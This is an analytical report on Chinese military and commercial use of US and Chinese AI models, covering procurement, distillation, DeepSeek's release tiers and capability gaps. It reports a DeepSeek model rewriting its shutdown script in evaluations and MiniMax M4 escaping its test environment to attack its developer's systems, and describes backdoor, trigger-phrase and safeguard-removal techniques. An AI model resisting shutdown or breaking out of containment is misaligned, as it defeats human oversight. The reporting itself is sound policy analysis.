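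The leading labs need American weights even less. Between January and July 2026, the largest original American open model was Inkling, with 952 billion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion. Moonshot could not have made a model that large by fine-tuning an American release alone, because no American developer had published one close to that size. K3's size shows that Moonshot can pay for and manage its own pre-training, though it doesn't guarantee the model's quality.

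A Chinese lab could still use an American open-weight model in less visible ways, such as sorting training data or writing practice questions. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. It could save the lab real work, but a lab with strong models of its own could use those instead. Closed American models are a more likely source of something Chinese labs cannot produce themselves, and US agencies have accused six leading Chinese developers of large-scale distillation from them. If a Chinese lab lost access to every American open-weight model today, it would probably notice little change in its best models.

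## Which models the Chinese military draws on now

The PLA now mostly asks for Chinese models. Its purchasing notices from 2025 and 2026 name DeepSeek most often, and lately they also name Alibaba's Qwen. The main studies of these notices don't mention any that name Llama. PLA researchers have also trained models on the outputs of closed American models, and Chinese AI companies appear to have done the same on a much larger scale.

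### What the military has asked to buy

The PLA buys some of its software through public notices that describe a task and invite bids. The earliest notice the House committees cite is from October 2024, a month before the ChatBIT reports. According to IANS, the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where it could adapt them for local use.

DeepSeek became the usual choice after it released R1 in January 2025. By March, the South China Morning Post had reported that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices over about six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. DroneXL (2025) cites a lower count from Jamestown of a dozen DeepSeek tenders that year,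 and only one for Qwen. Both counts are tiny for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, although most of those presumably have nothing to do with AI.

The tasks vary widely. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from three years. In August 2025, one unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice called for DeepSeek in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third for its use in "psychological attack" and propaganda. *China's cognitive war machine* (2026), from the security blog Krypt3ia, describes PLA papers on similar ideas, in which software would collect information about a population, write messages for particular groups, and adjust them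 according to how people responded.

Some units wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from Anhui province for a range that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July, apparently in 2026. The unit may have reissued its request, or the two accounts may give different dates for the same notice. The phrases could mean that the model would attack while trainees defend, or that it would help trainees attack.

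By 2026 the military was asking for several models at once. In January it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with DeepSeek and Qwen. In May it requested comments on a project to write software and build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks) using DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. All four had to run on an internal network without internet access. With four families of models set up, the military could switch between them if one fell behind.

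A notice is good evidence that a unit wanted something, but the contractor may never have delivered it. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Haver judges that the PLA probably uses DeepSeek for intelligence work, but relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model.

Developers' performance claims need particular care. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. At more than 200 scenarios a second, a language model could not have written much reasoning about each one unless the university had a great many chips, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment.

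The clearest accounts of actual use concern a military hospital and an aircraft design institute. The General Hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command authorised a DeepSeek model to help doctors plan treatment, according to Outsource Accelerator. In May 2025, a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said the institute's team was using DeepSeek in its research.

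### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit, the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not report what anyone discussed. Outsiders may have no way to check the finding, because the committees drew partly on classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

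The bureau could get Zhipu's published weights without visiting the company, so it may have come for help with fine-tuning or early access to something unreleased. It may also have come about something else, such as the security of Zhipu's own network.

Zhipu's models would interest a unit that breaks into computers. The House Homeland Security Committee says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified the company's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the model could build complete exploits, working programs that take advantage of software flaws. The developer rated it about as good at this as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost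 a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Why Chinese weights suit the PLA

The PLA's isolated networks explain why it wants open weights, but not why it prefers Chinese ones, since Llama runs offline just as well.

Language was a strong reason to choose Chinese models over US ones in 2023, but newer US models such as gpt-oss handle Chinese well. Chinese models are probably still better at military abbreviations and the style of official documents, which standard tests hardly cover.

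Hardware also influences the choice of model. McFaul and Bresnick found that many notices require domestic technology, and Cheung and Lau report that PLA researchers value DeepSeek because it runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. A group of suppliers already offers this combination. One of them, 100 Trust, is a private company in Shanxi province that may work on classified projects. It builds servers mainly around Huawei processors and won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools. A unit that wanted Llama instead would probably find fewer contractors offering it.

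The PLA also wants to avoid relying on a foreign supplier, an aim Cheung and Lau call "algorithmic sovereignty". A Llama user who has downloaded the weights still relies on Meta for the next version, and can't easily rule out hidden behaviour trained into the current one. An officer who approves a Chinese model also has less to explain if something goes wrong.

Some of the technical arguments in the PLA's literature are poor. One Chinese paper, summarised by Cheung and Lau, argues that DeepSeek can run on drones partly because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and prefer the "more compact" V3, but both models have 671 billion weights. At one byte each, that is 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100 GPUs can hold. R1 takes longer to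 answer because it writes out its reasoning, but a small drone can't carry the hardware for either model. The experts may have had the distilled versions in mind, which are much smaller.

According to Cheung and Lau, other PLA experts have complained that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively and that researchers tested DeepSeek on samples too small to support their conclusions.

A Chinese model can also be worse for intelligence work. Haver warns that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make the PLA's analysis less objective. An analyst who asks how people in Taiwan would respond to a blockade needs a frank answer, and an American model may be more likely to give one. The PLA could correct some of this bias by fine-tuning a Chinese model, but someone would have to approve training examples that contradict the Party.

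### A Llama model under DeepSeek's name

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, chips whose export to China the US restricts. McFaul and Bresnick report that the laboratory wanted to use them with two language models, "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, for research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics.

"DeepSeek-70B" is very probably a Llama model. Unity's *DeepSeek*, a research computing service's February 2025 catalogue of the company's models, lists only one with 70 billion weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. It is the larger of the two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned using R1. The Central Theatre Command's hospital appears to have chosen the same model, since Outsource Accelerator calls the hospital's model "R1-70B".

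If so, both institutions picked weights that Meta had pre-trained, and nearly all the computing that went into the model was American, which a count of notices by brand name doesn't show.

But neither institution needed Llama. The laboratory named a Qwen model in the same notice, and the hospital could have used DeepSeek's smaller distilled Qwen model, which was about as good overall. Both requests date from early 2025, and later notices list newer Chinese model families.

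The laboratory may have planned to fine-tune the two models as well as query them. Together they take up about 204 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on three H100s, and sixteen would be excessive for a few researchers asking questions. American hardware is much easier to find in PLA records than American models. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

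### Training on the answers of closed US models

Distillation lets a military institute train its own model on answers from an American model that it could never install. The institute can keep secrets out of its questions and run its own model offline to handle secret material.

Reuters reported in July 2026 on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents about this kind of distillation. The report drew on a Jamestown study, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), which discusses openly available papers from 2024 to 2026. Cheung says the review covers dozens of papers but does not give the search terms or the number of papers rejected. The examples can therefore show that such work exists, but not how common it is.

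The best example comes from the PLA's Unit 96941. Reuters described it as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise computer code, then trained smaller Chinese models on the summaries. They reported no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between the smaller models' summaries and GPT-3.5's.

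Code summaries help people maintain old software or understand programs that someone else wrote. But the result covers one narrow skill, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared in 2025. By then the unit could have downloaded a Chinese model that was better at code in general. The method would matter more with a stronger teacher model than GPT-3.5.

Cheung discusses several other papers under the heading of distillation, and they differ a lot in what they took from American models.

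| Institution | Subject | Did it train on a US language model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 96941 | Summarising code | Yes, GPT-3.5 |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | Step-by-step reasoning | Yes, OpenAI's InstructGPT |
| North University of China | Classifying text, with social media monitoring as a proposed use | Yes, Claude |
| CETC's smart city institute | Recognising people with street cameras | Apparently not |
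| Air Force Engineering University and partners | Attacking a stand-in for a closed model | Cheung names no US model |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Hiding tampering in a jointly trained model | No |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Hiding commands in pictures of tanks and warships | No, it only tested GPT-4o and Claude |

The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force under military command. Researchers at its laboratory and Xidian University collected eight answers per question from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that this greatly improved their own model. Some of the improvement came from their own work in correcting the answers.

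CETC's project uses a common engineering technique. An institute with a large model often trains a small one to imitate it, because the small one can run inside a camera. This is also distillation, but it doesn't require an American model. Cheung says that most of the public security work appears to use Chinese models as teachers, although those may themselves have been distilled from American ones.

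The University of Science and Technology of China's paper fits Cheung's argument even less well. Its title and Cheung's own note describe a way to plant a hidden fault in a model that several parties train together, but Cheung presents the paper as an attempt to avoid detection while copying a model. The Air Force paper also seems to be about attacks. In a typical black-box attack, researchers train a stand-in for a model they can't inspect, find inputs that fool the stand-in, and try them on the original. This could help the PLA disrupt another country's system, but it wouldn't give the PLA that system's abilities.

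A paper by researchers from the Cyberspace Force and the PLA Information Engineering University is more worrying for American developers. It presents methods for removing watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer can use to recognise a copied model. Cheung says these methods keep the abilities that the copy inherited.

Cheung does not name Llama or any other American open-weight model as the starting point for any of this work, but rarely names the models that researchers trained. Publication takes one to two years, so the papers describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, and Cheung therefore treats them as showing the minimum the PLA can do today. But Chinese open-weight models have improved so much since then that some institutes may no longer query American ones.

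### What the commercial labs took

The PLA may gain much more from American closed models through the commercial labs whose products it uses. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of these labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The military named all three companies' models in its May 2026 project.

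DeepSeek, the PLA's most frequent choice, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026) told Congress that a House committee had earlier found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to create R1. Critics made a similar accusation against Moonshot when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Moonshot denied it.

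Some of the public evidence that Chinese developers trained their models on American models' answers is weak. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used trick prompts to get past Chinese models' usual descriptions of themselves. Qwen-Max's answers then identified it as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI as its creator. A model could learn such answers from the many chatbot conversations on the public web, without its developer querying an American model. Anthropic's account records are better evidence because they cover requests that reached its servers.

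How much the labs gained is harder to estimate. Sixteen million exchanges is about 20 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its six distilled models. But the labs still had to pre-train their own large models, and Cheung calls distillation's role in Chinese AI important but "not decisive". The PLA receives whatever benefit there was in weights it can run offline, without an account with an American company.

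### How the PLA's sources rank

The evidence for the PLA's current sources, from strongest to weakest, is roughly as follows.

| Source | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models | Notices naming models for many different tasks | Few records of working systems |
| Closed US models, through Chinese labs | Anthropic's account records, and PLA requests for the same labs' models | Nobody has measured how much the models improved |
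| Closed US models, used directly | Papers by a PLA unit and a paramilitary police laboratory | Narrow experiments with old models |
| US open-weight models | Two 2025 records of a DeepSeek model that is probably Llama | Rests on the model's name, and Chinese substitutes existed |

US open-weight models come last because the evidence of their use is indirect and mostly old. The 2024 papers showed that military-linked researchers had used Llama, but they are weak evidence of what those researchers use now. Some units may still run copies of Llama they downloaded years ago, and they could do so without publishing a notice.

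But the same is true of DeepSeek's weights, and the PLA has still published dozens of notices asking for help to install and adapt them. If Llama were still in wide military use, at least a few units would probably have asked for the same help with it.

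## How Chinese labs might close their best models, and to whom

The PLA can run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models on isolated networks because both companies publish their weights. Chinese officials discussed limiting such releases in the summer of 2026, but by early December they had announced no limits. Some labs have set their own limits. On 3 December, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its most capable models, and MiniMax launched a new flagship model without publishing its weights.

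### What Beijing has discussed

In May 2026 Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on regulating open-source AI. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from 8 July, describes the three tiers they proposed. Developers of basic tools would only have to make a simple filing, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models could not release them publicly, or could release them only for use within China. Chinese users, such as a university in Wuhan, could still get these models if release were limited to China, but not if public release were banned. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion, but the proposal has no legal force.

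Reuters also reported that officials had met leading AI companies over the previous month. The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees exports, led the talks, and the state planning agency attended. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the talks were about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said this covered both closed and more open models. One said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. But officials had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. The ministry and the three companies did not answer Reuters's questions.

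It is hard to see how officials could limit overseas access to a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. The United States had trouble restricting access by nationality even for closed models. In June it ordered that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Chinese companies might be better at checking, since people in China already have to verify their identity to get online, but a check at download wouldn't stop people from sharing copies afterwards.

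At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. Openness was the first of four points in the speech, and the second was to "ensure security and controllability". The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

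He adds that the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials must have found the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether they would allow the release of a stronger model. In *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, says China might find open models too dangerous to release once their cyber and biological risks approach those of Mythos.

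The companies introduced the December limits themselves. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Beijing academic who calls the limits "self-initiated". Officials may have encouraged them privately, but no public order requires them.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary describes separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for publishing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model that DeepSeek has cleared for its website doesn't automatically qualify for open release.

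The filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights, so anyone who downloads a model runs it without them unless they add their own. DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation of V4-Pro from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, as 智东西 reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则* (2026). In one experiment, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the service's filters and 12% of the time with them.

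The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. For each, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the company plans to publish the weights, the evaluators test the model again with the service-level safeguards turned off, according to 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026).

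DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to a hosted model). It makes this comparison separately in each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still be placed in a strict tier because it is unusually good at hacking, for example.

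| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, extra safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No release unless the analysis documents a safety margin, plus committee approval |

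In DeepSeek's policy, a red line is a level of risk the company will not accept. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers a staged release. At L3, it must record a gap between the remaining risk and the red line before it can release the model. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

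DeepSeek makes all of these judgments itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, but it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. According to ChinaTechNews, it has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders may therefore never learn how close a decision to withhold a model was.

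The tiers depend on what a model can do, regardless of who wants to download it, so DeepSeek would withhold an L3 model's weights from a Chinese police bureau and an American start-up alike. But the policy covers only public weights and DeepSeek's web and API services. It doesn't cover private installations on a customer's own servers, so DeepSeek could supply a withheld model to a ministry or an army unit that way without violating the policy.

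### How a US release could loosen DeepSeek's conditions

If DeepSeek builds a model more capable than every published one in some risk area, that model falls into L2 or L3 by definition. It can fall into L1 only if another developer, which could be an American company, has already published a stronger one.

For one risk area, let c be the ability of DeepSeek's candidate model, o that of the strongest open-weight model and f that of the closed frontier. Then the tiers are

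L1: c < o

L2: o ≤ c < f

L3: c ≥ f

If a US company publishes a model with ability u, between o and f, the reference point rises from o to u, and every candidate between o and u moves from L2 to L1. For example, suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek candidate that scores 60 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a US company then publishes a model that scores 65, the DeepSeek candidate moves to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after a standard assessment. A candidate that scores 85 stays in L3.

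A US release could also help a candidate that stays in L2. When DeepSeek estimates a model's risk, it records how much releasing that model would add to existing risks, according to 智东西. The committee should find it easier to approve a model that can do little more than a model people can already download.

The effect would often be small. A candidate avoids the extra conditions only if it reaches L1 in all four risk areas, so an American model that is strong only at hacking would not exempt a candidate that is also in L2 for biology. Releases from any country count toward the reference point, and the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Amazon's Ergo lost to Kimi K3.1 Pro on most public tests, so it probably didn't raise the reference point much, although those tests don't directly measure DeepSeek's four risk areas. Another Chinese lab's next release could easily raise it more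 than Ergo did.

Closed American models also affect the tiers, because f rises when OpenAI or Anthropic offers a stronger model through an API, and some candidates then move from L3 to L2. A model that an American lab keeps to itself would not count, because DeepSeek compares its models with ones that outsiders can use. In cyber capability, most Chinese models are probably still some way from L3, since AISI found in July that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. But the strictest conditions apply if DeepSeek catches up in even one area.

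### MiniMax's M4

M4 has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most tasks the company observed. *MiniMax M4 출시* (박, 2026) reports that M4 beat all open-weight models on 27 of the 30 tests in the company's technical report, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro won the other three. M4 still trails the best closed models. On the coding test FrontierCode-AA 2.0, it scored 33.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8.

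At launch, M4 was available only through MiniMax's own services. Its public repository held a technical report and a notice that the weights would follow. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), a directory entry based on MiniMax's launch page, reports that the company plans to publish the weights once its own staff and outside evaluators have checked the model's safety, and that it hopes these checks will take only a few weeks. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) also reports a plan to publish in a few weeks. MiniMax has not set a date or announced a licence.

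Ma reports that MiniMax held some abilities back from the public version of its model and will offer them only to certain "compliant domestic research institutions". TrustList describes the same arrangement as a Cyber edition for approved security research institutions, but does not say that they must be Chinese. The claim that foreigners are excluded therefore rests on Ma's account of what MiniMax said.

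MiniMax is restricting abilities that a military cyber unit would want. The company found in testing that M4 could break modern encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. The model also found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax strengthened its internal security as a result.

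Neither account explains whether a PLA institute could count as a compliant research institution. It is also unclear whether approved users will get the weights or only an account on MiniMax's servers. A unit on an isolated network would need the weights because it couldn't reach those servers.

The restriction on the public version may not last once its weights are out, unless MiniMax removed the skills instead of just training the model to refuse. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) describes a stricter approach for a separate model, MIM, which MiniMax keeps in-house and lets only vetted researchers use. It is less certain what MIM is or how it relates to M4, because CoinLab is a cryptocurrency news site and credits MIM with breaking the ciphers, whereas Ma credits M4.

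### Labs that still publish weights

DeepSeek and MiniMax have recently promised further open releases, DeepSeek as a general policy and MiniMax for M4. For the other leading labs, the best evidence of their plans is what they have published lately. Alibaba opened Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, but at 35 billion weights, that model is weak evidence of the company's plans for its largest models. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu published GLM-5.3. Ma reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced new restrictions to curb misuse, but gives no details.

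Chinese labs kept some models closed even before December. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu each offer some closed models alongside their open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese lab that closed its best model would be extending this practice.

### Four kinds of closure

A lab could close its best models in at least four ways, and each would cut off different Chinese users.

| Kind of closure | Closest example | Who in China loses access |
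|---|---|---|
| Delayed weights | M4 since 3 December | Users on isolated networks, until the weights come out |
| Weights barred to foreigners | The limits discussed in July | Almost nobody |
| Weights kept in the lab but installed for state customers | None confirmed | Most universities and companies, rival labs, and state bodies without a contract |
| Hosted access only | Some existing closed models, and DeepSeek's L3 models if it withholds the weights | Users on isolated networks, and anyone who needs to alter the weights |

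A delay of a few weeks would do Chinese users little harm. A PLA unit would keep running the previous release, and everyone with an internet connection could use the new model through the hosted service. But if labs held weights back for a year, users on isolated networks would always be at least a year behind. Rival labs would suffer less, because they could distil the hosted model unless the developer stopped them.

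If labs barred only foreigners from downloading weights, the PLA, police forces, arms companies and Chinese universities would all keep their access. The main Chinese users to lose access might be people who work across borders, such as researchers at foreign universities. Chinese users also benefit from foreign developers, who compress popular Chinese models, adapt them to different chips, fine-tune them and let anyone download the results. Much of that work would stop, at least until someone leaked the weights.

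Private installation would preserve the military's access to the models but make access harder for smaller users. The PLA already hires contractors to set up models on its internal networks, so a lab could supply the weights under a similar contract. The lab might hand over a sealed copy that the customer could run but not alter, though a large state customer could probably negotiate for more access. Researchers on a project like ChatBIT, which a university team ran with a city research grant, could no longer just download a base model. They would have to persuade a lab to supply one or find a military partner with a contract.

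Closing only the largest models would hurt many of these smaller users less, though, because they lack the hardware to run them. At one byte per weight, M4 takes up about 2.74 terabytes, so storing the weights alone would take at least 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university groups have that much hardware to spare for one model. They would lose much more if labs also stopped publishing small models like Alibaba's latest.

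Hosted-only access would affect the military most, because a unit whose computers have no outside connection could not use the model. Of the ways to close a model, this is the most likely to make such a unit look for foreign weights. Universities and companies could still use the model online for as long as its developer let them. Rival labs could no longer build on the weights, though they might still learn from the model's answers.

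The lab would also have to supply all the computing for its users. Webster points out that Chinese labs have too few chips to easily serve users while training the next model, and that other companies can serve some of those users if the weights are open. More efficient models would ease this problem. MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 when each user receives 100 tokens a second. If that result holds under heavy use, MiniMax could serve many more customers on Chinese hardware without publishing the weights.

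## Whether US releases would become a main channel if Chinese labs closed their best models

MiniMax has not yet released the weights of M4, so a PLA unit on an isolated network cannot run it. If every leading Chinese lab withheld its best weights, the unit would have to choose between the last Chinese model it could download and whatever American companies had released since. A university or a lab such as Moonshot would have more options, so an American release that was very useful to the unit could be of almost no use to the lab.

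### The counterfactual gain

For a particular user and task, let U be the score of the best US open-weight model, and let A be the score of the best model the user could have without it. That alternative can come from any country and can be open or closed. The user's counterfactual gain from US releases is

G = max(0, U − A)

The gain cannot fall below zero, because nobody has to switch to a worse model.

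In Amazon's December comparison, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 on the company's own test of software tasks, so someone whose best alternative is Kimi would gain 6.8 points by using Ergo. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of work at a computer's command line, Ergo scored 46.2 and Kimi scored 63.3, so the same person would gain nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Ergo on both tests, so an engineer in Shenzhen who reaches Opus through a reseller would gain nothing from Ergo on either.

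US releases would be a main channel if this gain were large, either for many Chinese users or for the few who matter most to the military, and if other routes couldn't supply the same thing more easily. Three conditions can cancel an apparent gain.

At one byte per weight, Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up 1.1 terabytes, so a user needs at least fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold them. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily customers could initially run the model elsewhere, although it works with the most popular software for open models. A PLA unit with Huawei processors would need a contractor to adapt Ergo.

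The model also has to work well in Chinese, and recent US models mostly do. For some intelligence work, an American model may be the better choice because Chinese models can be censored. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese.

Finally, the user has to trust the weights. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then write faulty code. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that outsiders can't rule out such behaviour in Chinese weights without the training data, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss it. A Chinese security officer could raise the same concern about Ergo, and would probably add that Amazon runs cloud services for US intelligence agencies. The concern should matter less for translating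 news than for controlling a drone, because a person can check a translation.

### How far behind the models are

The most detailed measurements come from CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI treats the models as students who sit the same exam. Model i has an ability θᵢ, question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

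pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

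DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But a single ability score doesn't show how much a model's performance varies between tasks. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored far below it on the rewriting test. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only some of the questions.

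In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found Zhipu's model comparable overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The overall lag had apparently shrunk by two months since April. But the July results list no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done poorly, so the change in tests may explain some of the improvement.

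On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The estimates for individual models are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 that April, so Kimi could have been level with the frontier or more than eight months behind it.

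The lag is often longer on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capability in October 2026, and open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open models also lag further on long tasks. UK AISI used 70 narrow cyber tests and longer simulated attacks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*), and found GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old model on the narrow tests but with a seven-month-old one on the simulated attacks.

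Early reactions to a new model can be misleading. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at designing web pages and other visible parts of software. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber ability from that one benchmark. They also tested the American models with some safeguards turned off, so ordinary customers can get less from those models than the testers did.

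A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the frontier model is. The developer yaroslavvb calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Mowshowitz guesses that K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but adds that "the months are denser now" because more progress happens in each.

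Gaps expressed as percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. If one model answers 90% of a test's questions correctly and another answers 87%, the gap is about 3%, but the weaker model makes 30% more mistakes.

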